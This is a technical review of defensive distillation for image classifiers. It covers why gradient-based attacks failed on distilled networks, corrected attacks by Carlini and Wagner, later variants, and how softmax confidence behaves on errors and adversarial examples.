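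Gradients this small directly disable the attack if it computes them from the softmax scores. The 2015 paper had used the logits instead, because softmax led to extreme derivative values. But Papernot and colleagues used the softmax scores for the distilled networks, as they told Carlini and Wagner.

The table's results at T = 1 fit this explanation better than the argument from soft labels. Distillation at T = 1 also trains the student on soft labels, but it barely helped on digits, and on photographs the attack succeeded slightly more often than without distillation. The result on digits could be because a teacher's scores at T = 1 are nearly hard labels, but on photographs the average top score at T = 1 was 0.72, which leaves a good deal of information about the other classes.

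Papernot and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of the information in the teacher's labels about which classes resemble each other. They trained a digit classifier on labels softened by hand, with 0.9 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others, and the attack still succeeded 86% of the time. They concluded that the protection comes from the similarity information. But hand-softened labels also keep the logits small, because scores of 0.9 and 0.01 require a margin of only ln 90, or 4.5. The comparison changed both the similarity information and the size of the logits, so it cannot separate their effects.

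Papernot and colleagues say the success rate levels off at high temperatures because the scores can hardly become any softer. At T = 40, the average top score on photographs was 0.11, close to the 0.10 that each of ten classes would get if all were equal. Rounding is another possible cause, since a gradient already rounded to zero cannot shrink further.

As a measure of robustness, they also recorded the smallest share of input values that the attack had to change to reach any wrong class, averaged over the test images. It rose from 1.55% to 13.79% on digits at T = 20 and from 0.39% to 2.56% on photographs at T = 50. These figures depend on the attack as much as on the network, because a better attack might succeed with a smaller change. The figure for digits is also close to the limit of 14.29%, as one would expect if failed attacks counted as having changed all 112 pixels.

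Papernot and colleagues acknowledged that other attacks might still work, although they expected the defence to help against those too. They also wrote that it was unclear how an attacker could exploit knowledge of the distillation, but Carlini and Wagner soon found ways to do so.

### Confidence after distillation

Papernot and colleagues also measured how distillation affects confidence on ordinary photographs. For each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images they computed

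$$C(X) = \begin{cases} \max_i F_i(X) & \text{if the predicted class is correct} \\ 0 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

and averaged the results:

| Distillation temperature | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of C(X) | 71.85% | 71.99% | 78.05% | 80.77% | 81.06% |

They interpreted the steady rise as the network becoming more confident. The test on digits was inconclusive because the values were already near 99% and had little room to rise.

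Errors count as zero, so the average cannot exceed the network's accuracy. At T = 20 the accuracy was 81.39%, so the average of 81.06% is nearly the maximum. Dividing the average by the accuracy gives an average confidence of 99.6% on correct answers. At T = 1 the same calculation gives roughly 87% to 90%, allowing for the small changes in accuracy that Papernot and colleagues report.

This rise is further evidence that the logits grew. The students all ran at T = 1 in this test, so their confidence would have stayed about the same if training at a higher temperature had not enlarged their logits.

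The measure leaves out confidence on wrong answers, which Papernot and colleagues did not report. Suppose two students both have an accuracy of 81.39% and an average confidence of 99.6% on correct answers, but their average confidence on wrong answers is 40% for the first and 99% for the second. Both would score 81.06% in the table, but their average confidence over all images would be 88.5% and 99.5%. The first student would be overconfident by about 7 percentage points and the second by 18. A defender could catch many of the first student's errors with a confidence threshold, but would find the second's much harder to catch.

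The second student is probably closer to the truth. If the logits grow 20-fold, an error's margin of 0.3 becomes 6, and if two classes dominate, its confidence rises from 0.57 to 0.998. Only errors very close to a decision boundary would still have low confidence.

Papernot and colleagues nevertheless saw the rise in confidence as an advantage, writing that raising it over much of the input space "should lead to strictly better models". This makes sense if confidence measures how hard it is to change a network's correct answer. One of the attacks they listed only lowers confidence to make the answer ambiguous, and a network with a confidence of 0.996 seems better protected against that than one at 0.88. But the same large logits also raise confidence in wrong answers and narrow the low-confidence band around each decision boundary. The conclusion is also in tension with their argument for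 soft labels, which was that hard labels force a network to make overly confident predictions.

### The fast gradient sign method

The first tests used an attack that changes a few pixels by a large amount. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel tested the defence against the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by a small amount. The method computes the gradient of the loss once and moves each pixel by a fixed step ε in the direction of the gradient's sign at that pixel. With ε = 0.3, on a scale where pixels range from 0 to 1, the attack succeeded on 88.03% of the 10,000 test digits without distillation. With distillation at T = 100, it succeeded on fewer than 1.5%.

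The two attacks share a weakness, so this result supports the defence less than it seems to. The fast gradient sign method uses only the signs of the gradient, so shrinking the gradient by a factor of 10²⁰ would make no difference as long as the signs stayed correct. But a gradient of exactly zero has no sign, so it provides no direction for changing the input. Carlini and Wagner found that the gradients on distilled networks were almost always zero.

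Rounding does not fully explain why attacks on distilled networks fail. When Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by T to restore the gradients, the fast gradient sign method still mostly failed, and they could not explain why. The method takes only one step and is designed for speed rather than precision, so its failure is weak evidence that no adversarial examples exist nearby. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, McDaniel and others used an undistilled substitute network to compute the same kind of perturbation, which fooled the distilled network at every temperature they tried. They suggested that distillation reduces gradients only near the training points.

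### The 2017 revision and later variants

In *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), Papernot and McDaniel accepted that the original defence suffers from gradient masking: it destroys the gradients an attack needs without making the network less prone to error. Their revised version keeps the temperature at 1 throughout and adds an extra class for outliers, so the student can label an input as suspicious.

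The soft labels now come from a measure of the first network's uncertainty. Papernot and McDaniel run each training image through that network 20 times, randomly switching off some of its units each time, and measure how much the logits vary. If this variance is σ(x) for image x and the largest value in the training set is σ_max, the student's label is

$$k_{\text{outlier}} = \alpha\,\frac{\sigma(x)}{\sigma_{\max}}, \qquad k_{\text{correct}} = 1 - \alpha\,\frac{\sigma(x)}{\sigma_{\max}}$$

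with zero for every other class. They set α to 0.9, so an image with half the largest variance gets 0.45 for "outlier" and 0.55 for its correct class. The student's loss also includes a term based on the gap between the correct class's logit and the largest wrong one, which is meant to help against very small perturbations.

This design keeps little of the original reasoning. It does not use a high temperature, and its labels no longer show which classes resemble each other. The student has a class trained to indicate uncertainty, so a defender need not rely on the top score being low.

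Papernot and McDaniel tested the revision on digits. Accuracy fell from 98.41% to 97.28%, and the student labelled fewer than 1% of clean images as outliers. Three attacks, including Carlini and Wagner's, had fooled the undefended network 90.8% to 96.0% of the time. Against the fast gradient method and the pixel-pair attack, the revised student recovered the correct digit or flagged an outlier for a large share of images when the Euclidean size of the change was below 4. Carlini and Wagner's attack still succeeded when its margin κ was set between 2 and 2.5.

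Attacks computed on a separate network did about as well as attacks computed on the student itself. This is some evidence against gradient masking, which would be expected to make the attacks from the separate network more successful. However, the student learns about uncertainty only from clean training images, and what it learns has to generalize to attacked ones. Papernot and McDaniel called their evaluation preliminary.

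The original procedure is still in use. *A Structured Tour of Optimization with Finite Differences* (2025) applies it at T = 100 to make a digit classifier more robust, although defensive distillation is not enough on its own, according to the survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Temperature has also been used recently as a defence without a teacher and student. Xuan, Yang and Li (2025) report in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax* that networks trained at higher temperatures better resist untargeted gradient-based attacks. Larger logits alone can weaken such attacks, so this gain may not mean that the decision boundaries have moved.

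In *E-SMAD*, Naseem, Hu and colleagues (2026) train several students from one teacher and average the students' logits. Like the original paper, they argue that soft labels smooth the decision boundaries. But they give each class its own temperature when they compute the soft labels. The correct class gets the lowest temperature, and the other classes get higher ones, arranged randomly and differently for each student. The students therefore learn from different labels for the same image, which is meant to stop a single perturbation from fooling them all.

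## Re-tests of distilled networks with corrected attacks

Attacks may have had low success rates on distilled networks because distillation moved adversarial examples too far from the original inputs, or only because it stopped the attacks from finding them. Carlini and Wagner tested this in two papers in July and August 2016. Using attacks that allow for the larger logits, they found adversarial examples on distilled networks about as reliably as on ordinary ones.

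### Why two versions of the pixel-pair attack failed

Carlini and Wagner trained the nine-layer digit classifier of Papernot and colleagues with and without distillation at T = 100. The two networks had accuracies of 99.1% and 99.4%. The average logit size was 5.8 without distillation and 482 with it, an 83-fold increase. The standard deviations were 6.4 and 457, so the ratio need not hold for any particular image.

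The two figures may be averages per logit instead of sums over all ten. If the absolute values of the ten logits added up to 5.8, the confidence could be at most 0.973, which is low for such an accurate digit classifier. The ratio between the two figures is 83 either way.

With logits this large, the losing scores also round to zero in 32-bit arithmetic once the margin exceeds about 88, which is 1.06 in the original units. With two classes, every image that the ordinary network scores above 0.74 would therefore get scores of exactly 1 and 0.

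The derivatives of the softmax scores also round to zero, which disabled the version of the pixel-pair attack that Papernot and colleagues had used. Carlini and Wagner found that two other attacks, L-BFGS and DeepFool, failed for the same reason. L-BFGS minimises the size of the change plus the cross-entropy loss, and DeepFool repeatedly estimates where the nearest decision boundary lies and steps towards it.

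The original version of the pixel-pair attack also failed, even though it uses the logits, whose derivatives do not vanish. For each pair of pixels, it computes α, the rate at which the target class's logit rises as both pixels brighten, and β, the same rate for the sum of the other nine logits. It then picks the pair with the largest −αβ among those with α > 0 and β < 0.

The attack is flawed because β counts all nine other classes equally, although only the leading ones affect the label. Suppose a change raises the target's logit by 10 and each of the others by 1. The target gains 9 on every competitor, but β is 9, so the attack rejects the change. In Carlini and Wagner's example, a pixel raises the target's logit by 10 and the least likely class's by 15. The attack rejects this pixel too, even though the least likely class would still score practically zero.

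Carlini and Wagner argue that distillation makes this weakness worse by enlarging the logits, but larger logits cannot be the whole reason. If every logit grew 83-fold, so would α and β for every pair, and the attack would choose the same pixels. Distillation must also change the logits unevenly, for instance by making those of unlikely classes more sensitive to individual pixels, though they did not measure this.

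### Undoing the scale

The repair in the July paper was to divide the logits by the distillation temperature before computing gradients:

$$\hat{F}(x) = \text{softmax}(Z(x)/T)$$

Only the attacker uses this rescaled function. The distilled network still runs at temperature 1, and the attack succeeds only if that network outputs the target label.

Carlini and Wagner also replaced the product −αβ with the difference α − β and changed one pixel at a time instead of two, which made the search 768 times more efficient. Because the ten scores add up to 1, their derivatives with respect to any pixel add up to 0. β therefore equals −α, so the new rule picks the pixel that raises the target's score fastest.

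At T = 100, the repaired attack reached its target 96.4% of the time, while the attack in the original test had a success rate of 0.45%. The repaired attack changed 36.4 pixels on average, or 4.7% of the image. It also worked at the other temperatures from 1 to 100.

The same attack succeeded less often on an ordinary network, 86% of the time, and changed 45 pixels on average. Carlini and Wagner warned that the comparison was "not entirely fair", because they had adapted the attack to distilled networks. In tests by Papernot and colleagues, the unmodified attack succeeded 95.89% of the time on an ordinary network. The success rates are nearly equal when each network is tested with the attack that works better on it, so the 86% figure is not evidence that distillation made the network easier to fool.

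This is the gradient masking that Papernot and McDaniel acknowledged in 2017. The gradients vanish from the softmax scores but remain in the logits.

Later defences had related faults. *Geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training*, for example, weights training images differently in the loss. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) found that the method's apparent robustness to a standard gradient attack disappeared when the attacker multiplied the logits by a suitable constant before softmax.

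The attack in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) needs no such constant. It uses differences between logits and, like Croce and Hein's loss, does not depend on the logits' scale. Attacks based on cross-entropy still need a correction for rounding errors, according to *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025).

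### Distance to the nearest adversarial example

The August paper measured how small a change can fool a distilled network. Carlini and Wagner first compared seven objective functions for the attack on an ordinary digit classifier, with 1,000 attempts for each. One function based on the difference between softmax scores reached a random target in only 44% of attempts, while the same function based on logits always succeeded. Cross-entropy, used in earlier attacks, also succeeded every time, but its changes were 25% larger on average.

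The flatness of softmax explains much of this difference. The attack minimises the size of the change plus a constant c times the objective. Near the original image, the softmax scores are so flat that the search starts moving only if c is very large. At the decision boundary, the same c is far too large, so the search takes the quickest route across instead of the one that changes the image least.

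The final attack therefore uses the difference between logits, with the margin setting κ at 0. Larger logits do not disable it, because the attack searches for a suitable c. If the objective becomes 83 times larger, a c that is 83 times smaller restores the balance.

Carlini and Wagner built three versions of their attack, one for each measure of change. The version for Euclidean (L2) distance solves the problem above directly. The second is meant to change as few pixels as possible. It runs the Euclidean attack repeatedly, each time ruling out changes to the pixel that contributes least. The third penalises every change above a limit and keeps lowering the limit.

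All three attacks succeeded on every image tested, with and without distillation at T = 100. The table gives the average change needed to reach a random target class, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Measure | Digits, ordinary | Digits, distilled | Photographs, ordinary | Photographs, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pixels changed | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| Euclidean distance | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
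| Largest change to a pixel | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation "has added almost no value". That reasonably describes the results on digits, where the Euclidean distance rose by 25%, but it fits the results on CIFAR-10 photographs less well, where that distance rose by 82% and the largest change to a pixel rose by 77%.

These are still tiny changes. Spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values of a photograph, a distance of 0.60 changes each value by about 2.8 brightness levels out of 255, compared with 1.5 on the ordinary network. Distillation barely hinders an attacker who can always succeed with changes this small. But "almost no value" understates its effect, because the adversarial examples were almost twice as far from the original images.

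An attack finds only an upper limit on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, so the increase could mean that the attack works less well on distilled networks. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) provides a check with an attack that uses only the predicted label. It starts from random noise that the network labels differently from the original image, then moves towards the original in small random steps, keeping each step only if the label stays wrong. Vanishing gradients and rounded scores cannot affect this attack, but it is slow, needing about 1.2 million queries per image on one large photograph classifier.

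Brendel and colleagues used the same architectures and training code as Carlini and Wagner. They reported the median squared distance per input value, which distillation raised from 0.0036 to 0.0042 on digits and from 0.0000056 to 0.000013 on photographs. The distance itself, found by taking square roots, rose by 8% and 52%. They described the changes needed to fool the networks with and without distillation as fairly similar in size, and concluded that distillation does not significantly increase robustness.

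*Enhanced Attacks on Defensively Distilled Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) also reports the increase on photographs. Its attack uses the same difference between logits but limits the change to each colour value. To succeed every time, the attack needed a limit of 7 brightness levels on the ordinary network and about 10 on distilled ones. Distillation therefore probably moves the boundary slightly outwards on photographs, possibly because soft labels have more overfitting to correct there than on digits. The photograph classifier is 98% accurate on its training images but 80% accurate on test images.

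A higher temperature does not seem to increase the distance. Carlini and Wagner trained digit classifiers at temperatures from 1 to 100 and, like Papernot and colleagues, saw the success rate of the pixel-pair attack fall rapidly. But the average distance found by their Euclidean attack had a correlation of only −0.05 with temperature. This test covered only digits, but Liu and colleagues found that a single limit was enough for nearly complete success on photographs over a wide range of temperatures.

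### High-confidence examples and transfer

Attackers can also fool a distilled network without using its gradients, because adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an image made to fool one network also fools another. A minimal adversarial example lies so close to the first network's decision boundary that a small difference between the networks can put it on the correct side of the second network's boundary. An image pushed further past the first boundary should transfer more reliably.

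Carlini and Wagner tested this by raising κ, the margin by which the wrong class must lead on the first network. They trained two ordinary digit classifiers, each on half the training data, then made adversarial examples on one and tried them on the other. The success rate rose steadily with κ and reached nearly 100% at about κ = 20. When the second network was distilled at T = 100, nearly complete transfer required κ = 40.

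The distilled network needed a higher κ, which suggests that distillation moved the decision boundary further away or changed its shape. This would fit the slightly greater distances on digits. The distilled network's larger logits do not explain the higher κ, because the margin is measured on the ordinary network. Only the label that the distilled network assigns matters, and rescaling its logits cannot change that label.

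Confidence on the first network would not show which images transfer best, because the wrong class's score rounds to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic at a margin of 20 as well as at 40.

Liu and colleagues found further evidence of gradient masking by transferring examples between distilled networks. They assumed an attacker who sees only the softmax scores. In exact arithmetic this does not limit the attack, because the difference between the logarithms of two scores equals the difference between their logits. But on distilled networks the small scores round to zero, which has no finite logarithm. They added a small constant to each score to avoid this, but the attack still succeeded only about 20% of the time at T = 5. Adding random noise to the image at every step of the search raised the success rate to over 85%.

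The attack became much less effective at higher temperatures, but images made on a low-temperature network also fooled high-temperature ones:

| Temperature of the network used to make the images | Success at T = 5 | Success at T = 20 | Success at T = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87% | 84% | 79% |
| 20 | 47% | 56% | 47% |
| 100 | 27% | 24% | 27% |

The success rate depends almost entirely on the network used to make the images. The network at T = 100 was nearly as easy to fool as the one at T = 5, but using it to search for adversarial examples was much harder. If a high temperature made a network robust, the rates would also fall sharply from left to right. The rates are all multiples of 1/90, which suggests about 90 attempts per rate, so differences of a few percentage points within a row could easily be chance.

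### The fast gradient sign anomaly

The fast gradient sign method still failed on distilled networks after Carlini and Wagner rescaled the logits, and vanishing gradients do not explain this failure. They cited the July 2016 report by Papernot and McDaniel for this result, but that report does not describe any test with rescaled logits.

*Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Ross and Doshi-Velez, 2017) explains why the method fails before rescaling. Ross and Doshi-Velez ran it on networks distilled at T = 50. On handwritten digits, the resulting images were usually identical to the originals because the gradients had rounded to zero. But a targeted version, which lowers the loss for a chosen wrong class instead of raising the loss for the correct one, did fool the distilled networks.

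Katzir and Elovici explained this result through the derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to a logit, which equals the class's score minus its label. The label is 1 for the class in the loss and 0 for the others. When the correct class has a score of 1, the ordinary method gets a derivative of 1 − 1 = 0. The targeted method uses the wrong class as the label and gets 0 − 1 = −1, so it still has a gradient to follow.

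With two classes, the difference comes entirely from rounding. If F₁ is the score of the correct class, F₂ that of the wrong class and m the logit of the correct class minus that of the wrong one, the two gradients are

$$\nabla_x(-\ln F_1) = -F_2\,\nabla_x m, \qquad \nabla_x(-\ln F_2) = F_1\,\nabla_x m$$

The untargeted method moves up the first gradient and the targeted method moves down the second, so both lower m. Because they use only the signs of the gradients, they would produce the same image in exact arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, F₂ can round to zero while F₁ is 1, and then only the targeted method works.

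Among untargeted attacks, defensive distillation is highly effective only against those that follow the cross-entropy gradient and lose it to rounding. The label-only attack of Brendel and colleagues is also untargeted, and it succeeded on distilled networks. Katzir and Elovici's conclusion that defensive distillation is highly effective against untargeted attacks is therefore too broad.

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* suggests that distillation reduces gradients only near the training images. Katzir and Elovici correct this, arguing that distillation removes gradients wherever the network is correct, whether or not a training image is nearby. If an adversarial example made for another network crosses the distilled network's decision boundary, distillation only makes the network more confident in the wrong label.

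None of this explains the failure after rescaling, when the scores no longer round to 1 and 0. The failure before rescaling is also hard to explain, because Carlini and Wagner define the fast gradient sign method in its targeted form, which should have worked even with the original logits. Their code may have computed the softmax scores first and then taken logarithms, in which case the target's score would have rounded to zero before the code could compute a useful gradient.

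The attack's general weakness may account for part of the remaining failure. On ordinary networks, the targeted method reached a random target class for only 42% of digits and 51% of photographs, even though Carlini and Wagner searched for the best step size for each image. For the hardest target class, the rates were 0% and 1%. Carlini and Wagner did not report a success rate for the distilled network with rescaled logits, so it is unclear how much of the failure is due to distillation.

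### Scores on attacked images

None of these studies lists the softmax scores of attacked images for matched ordinary and distilled networks under the same attack, which would allow a direct comparison of their confidence. Liu and colleagues write that a distilled network's largest score is 1.0 or very close to it and that the others are zero or nearly zero, but they do not list the scores of attacked images or compare them with those of an ordinary network.

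Katzir and Elovici plotted the softmax scores of classifiers that distinguish between two digits, and the distilled network's scores all lay at (1, 0) or (0, 1). Ross and Doshi-Velez plotted the logarithms of the scores for several digit classifiers, and the distilled network gave far smaller scores than the others to the classes it did not predict. Neither plot isolates minimal adversarial examples, which are the images where the ordinary network's two leading scores should be nearly equal.

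The contrast between a wrong answer at 0.52 and one at 0.999 is therefore calculated from measured logits. Carlini and Wagner's results on digits allow a rough estimate. The distilled network's logits were 83 times larger than the ordinary network's, and its adversarial examples were 25% further away. If the margin shrinks steadily on the way to the boundary, it changes about 66 times faster per unit of distance on the distilled network. An attack that overshoots the boundary by a margin of 0.1 on the ordinary network gives the wrong class a score of about 0.52. The same attack would overshoot by 6.6 on the distilled network, for a score of about 0.999.

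The estimate assumes that margins grow in proportion to the average logit and that both attacks overshoot by the same distance. An attack that takes smaller steps near the boundary could still stop at a near-tie. The same calculation is not possible for photographs because Carlini and Wagner did not report the size of the logits.

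## Confidence measured on the errors of ordinary networks

An ordinary network gives a wrong answer with nearly equal scores when an attack stops at the decision boundary, but most measured errors arise in other ways. Its average confidence is usually well above 0.5 on mistakes made without an attacker and on attacks that continue past the boundary.

### Errors without an attacker

Hendrycks and Gimpel tested how well a low top score predicts an error by comparing the confidence of right and wrong answers on several tasks.

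| Task | Error rate | Average confidence when wrong | AUROC for detecting errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.7% | 86% | 97% |
| Photographs, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 5.0% | 80% | 93% |
| Photographs, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 20.7% | 66% | 87% |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 11.9% | 74% | 82% |
| Newsgroup posts, 15 subjects | 7.3% | 53% | 89% |
| Parts of speech in news text | 3.7% | 71% | 96% |

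These averages limit how many of the errors can be near-ties. The wrong answers on digits have an average confidence of 86%, so at most 35% of them can have a confidence of 60% or less, even if all the others have a confidence of 100%. For the ten-class photographs, the limit is 50%.

The scores are still useful for ranking. A detector that flagged digits at random would be right about 1.7% of the time, because the network misclassified that share of them. A detector that flagged the lowest-scoring digits first was right about 48% of the time, averaged over the possible thresholds.

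Guo and colleagues measured how far confidence exceeds accuracy. On the hundred-class photographs, the calibration error was 4.9% for LeNet, a five-layer network from the 1990s, and 16.5% for a 110-layer residual network. Two large networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, had errors of 5.5% and 6.3%. Temperature scaling reduced the residual network's error to 1.3% and the ImageNet networks' errors to about 2%.

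Guo and colleagues varied one feature of training at a time. Calibration worsened with more layers, wider layers, less weight decay and batch normalisation, which standardises a layer's values during training. They did not claim to have found the cause. But in one training run, test error fell from 29% to 27% while the cross-entropy on test images rose, so the network's probability estimates got worse even as its classification improved.

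Even a perfectly calibrated network would make some confident errors. Suppose one gives 900 answers at a confidence of 0.98 and 100 at 0.60. It gets 18 wrong in the first group and 40 in the second, so 31% of its errors have a confidence of 0.98.

Overconfidence is also less common than it was in 2017. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three older ImageNet classifiers with three newer ones and found that the newer ones tend to be underconfident on ordinary test images. One newer model, ConvNeXt, had 86.2% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.094. If it was underconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 0.77. An older vision transformer was less accurate, at 81.8%, but better calibrated, with an error of 0.038.

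Blurred, noisy or otherwise degraded images raise confidence relative to accuracy, so they made the older networks extremely overconfident but moved the newer ones from underconfidence towards calibration. Temperature scaling fitted on clean images could therefore make the newer networks' calibration worse on degraded ones. It increased one network's calibration error by 0.034 on the most degraded images.

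Hekler and colleagues did not isolate the cause of the underconfidence, but they suspect training more than architecture. When they retrained some of the same architectures on medical images, the less accurate networks were again worse calibrated. A defender therefore cannot assume that a recent architecture will be underconfident on a new task.

The ranking of predictions by confidence has held up better than the calibration of confidence. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) compared the top softmax score with 18 alternatives that need no retraining, using current ImageNet classifiers. For a vision transformer, the top softmax score detected errors with an AUROC of about 88% on clean images and an average of 85% over 77 degraded or unusual test sets. The averages for two other networks were 85% and 83%. Only one alternative beat it on any of the three networks, by 0.02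 percentage points. Using the largest logit instead reduced the averages to between 79% and 81%.

An AUROC of 88% still means that a random wrong answer has higher confidence than a random right one about 12% of the time. Shin and Kim trace part of the problem to the score being a single number. The vision transformer represents each image as 768 internal values before it computes the logits. For any given image, small changes in 767 of the 768 independent directions leave the confidence almost unchanged, so a confidence threshold can't detect an error that shows up only in those directions.

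Shin and Kim's own method also measures how far an image's internal values lie from those of correctly classified training images of the predicted class. This raised the averages by 0.1 to 0.9 percentage points. They left attacked images to future work, and their method cannot detect an image whose internal values look typical of the wrong class in every direction.

### Attacks with a fixed step

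*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method and reported some of the earliest measurements of confidence under attack. The step size was 0.25 for digits, with pixels ranging from 0 to 1, and 0.1 for photographs, with pixels on a different scale. The maxout networks in the table have units that output the largest of several weighted sums.

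| Network | Images | Error rate under attack | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier without hidden layers | Digits | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | Digits | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | Photographs | 87.2% | 96.6% |

None of these networks had been distilled, yet two of them gave their wrong answers with confidence close to 1. The attack always takes its full step, even when a smaller one would have changed the label, so most images end up well past the decision boundary.

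Goodfellow and colleagues explain why a small change to every pixel can change the margin so much. Suppose the margin is a weighted sum of an image's 784 pixels and the weights have an average absolute size of 0.05. Moving every pixel by 0.25 in the worst direction changes the margin by 0.25 × 784 × 0.05 = 9.8. An image that had a margin of 5 for the correct class then has a margin of 4.8 for the wrong class, with a confidence of 0.992. A step of 0.128 would produce a near-tie. Deep networks are not linear, but when Goodfellow and colleagues increased the step on a maxout network, the logits changed along nearly straight segments and the scores became more extreme.

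Goodfellow and colleagues also tested a radial basis function network. The attack made it misclassify 55.4% of digits, but its average confidence on those errors was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits. A softmax over ten classes cannot have confidence that low, because its top score is always at least 10%. The radial basis function network scores each class separately, so it can give all ten a low score. Goodfellow and colleagues regard low confidence as the right response to an unfamiliar image, but they had trouble training deeper networks of this kind that also classified well.

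Subramanya, Srinivas and Babu (2017) came closest to a large-scale test of attacks that stop at the boundary. In *Confidence estimation in Deep Neural networks via density modelling*, they ran DeepFool, which looks for the nearest boundary and stops soon after crossing it, on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Confidence was higher on the attacked image than on the original in 5,795 cases, about 12%.

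That is consistent with near-ties, which should lower the confidence of most images. The images whose confidence rose were not necessarily confident errors. With 1,000 classes, a clean image may have a top score of only 0.35, and an attack that takes some of the score from the minor classes could produce a near-tie at 0.45. Subramanya and colleagues counted the increases but did not report their size, so it is unknown how many of the 5,795 images reached a high score.

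*Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (2018) states as a general fact that networks are more confident in the wrong class on an adversarial example than in the correct class on a legitimate input. This can be true for an attack that takes a large fixed step, but the DeepFool result contradicts it for an attack that stops early.

### Confident answers on unrecognisable images

An attacker who does not need the input to resemble a real photograph can search for a high score directly. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) did this with an evolutionary algorithm that starts from random images, mutates them, and keeps the highest-scoring image so far for each class. One version mutates each pixel separately and produces something like television static, while the other mutates a small program that draws regular patterns.

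On a digit classifier, both methods reached a median confidence of 99.99% within 200 rounds, with images that no person would read as digits. On an ImageNet classifier, the patterned images reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 rounds, similar to the network's confidence on natural photographs. The static reached only 21.59% after 20,000 rounds, although for 45 of the 1,000 classes at least one image scored 99% or more.

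The number of classes may explain part of the gap between digits and ImageNet. If all the losing classes have equal logits, the winning logit must exceed them by ln 9, about 2.2, to reach a confidence of 0.5 among ten classes, but by ln 999, about 6.9, among a thousand. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the number of similar classes may also explain the unusually low scores for cats and dogs. ImageNet has separate classes for many breeds, so an image that looks like one spaniel also raises the scores of the others. But they also consider it possible that the network had learned these animals better because it had seen more of them.

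Retraining did not solve the problem on digits. Nguyen and colleagues added the fooling images to the training data as an extra class, and the new network learned to recognise them. The evolutionary algorithm then found other images that fooled the new network, and the same thing happened over many repetitions.

A network can make confident errors on random noise, without any search for inputs that fool it. Goodfellow and colleagues gave 10,000 images of pure random noise to a maxout digit classifier, and counted an error if any digit scored above 0.5. The network made this error on 98.35% of the images, with an average confidence of 92.8%. When they replaced softmax with a separate score for each class, the error rate fell to 68%. Training on noise reduced it to zero, but a single gradient step applied to the noise could still fool the network.

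Such images show that a network can give high scores to inputs that do not resemble its training data. A softmax score only compares the classes with one another, so one class can score far higher than the others even if none fits the input. Because these images have no correct class, they cannot show how confidence behaves near a boundary between two plausible answers.

### Strong attacks with a score near 0.6

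Low confidence is an equally unreliable sign that an attack is weak. To make their three "radio" images, Ozbulak and colleagues kept raising the "radio" logit long after the label had changed. The logit reached about 4,000 in one image, while no genuine validation image had exceeded about 23 for that class.

To find out what the score does not show, they measured an attack's strength by whether it transferred to a second network. They chose 2,500 validation images that AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50 all labelled correctly, and attacked every image on each network for up to 500 steps. After each step they recorded the largest logit, the confidence and whether the image also fooled the other two networks.

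The first version of the attack raised the logit of one wrong class. Confidence jumped to 1 almost immediately, while the logit and the transfer rate kept rising. A defender who saw only the confidence score could not have distinguished an image that fooled one network from an image that fooled several.

The second version raised the logits of two wrong classes together. At each step it raised the lower one more, to keep the two close. This kept confidence at about 0.6 while a growing share of the images made on VGG-16 also fooled ResNet-50. Confidence can fall further if more classes tie for the highest score, to about 0.25 with four classes.

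A rule that rejects images scoring below 0.9 would still stop these images, but a defender who used the score to decide which attacks deserve attention would dismiss them as weak.

Ozbulak and colleagues did not limit the size of the alterations, except by requiring valid pixel values. They expected attacks with a size limit to give the same pattern of logits and scores, but did not test this, and a tight limit would presumably keep the logits from reaching the thousands. For each pair of networks, they also discarded the 200 to 500 images that had not transferred after 500 steps. The transfer rate therefore has to reach 100% by the end, and only how the scores change along the way is informative.

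They suggest checking the logits as a first defence, since a value of 4,000 is easy to spot. But they add that logits alone are not enough, because the largest logit drops quickly when an attack targets several classes at once. The next section covers detectors that use logits.

### Adversarially trained networks

Adversarial training, the most widely used defence, adds attacked images with their correct labels to the training data. Goodfellow and colleagues found that it lowered a maxout network's error rate under their attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Average confidence on misclassified images fell from 97.6% to 81.4%, which the researchers still considered high.

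*Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) compares 71 adversarially trained networks from a public ranking with ordinarily trained networks of the same architectures, under two attacks. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small gradient steps within a limit on the change to each pixel, and normally continues after the label has changed. Squares doesn't use gradients, and instead makes random changes within a limit until the label changes.

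The table gives the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones by confidence, for two of the architectures on CIFAR-10 photographs.

| Network | Clean images | PGD | Squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, ordinary | 90% | 9% | 83% |
| ResNet, adversarially trained | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Wide ResNet, ordinary | 93% | 28% | 91% |
| Wide ResNet, adversarially trained | 88% | 96% | 98% |

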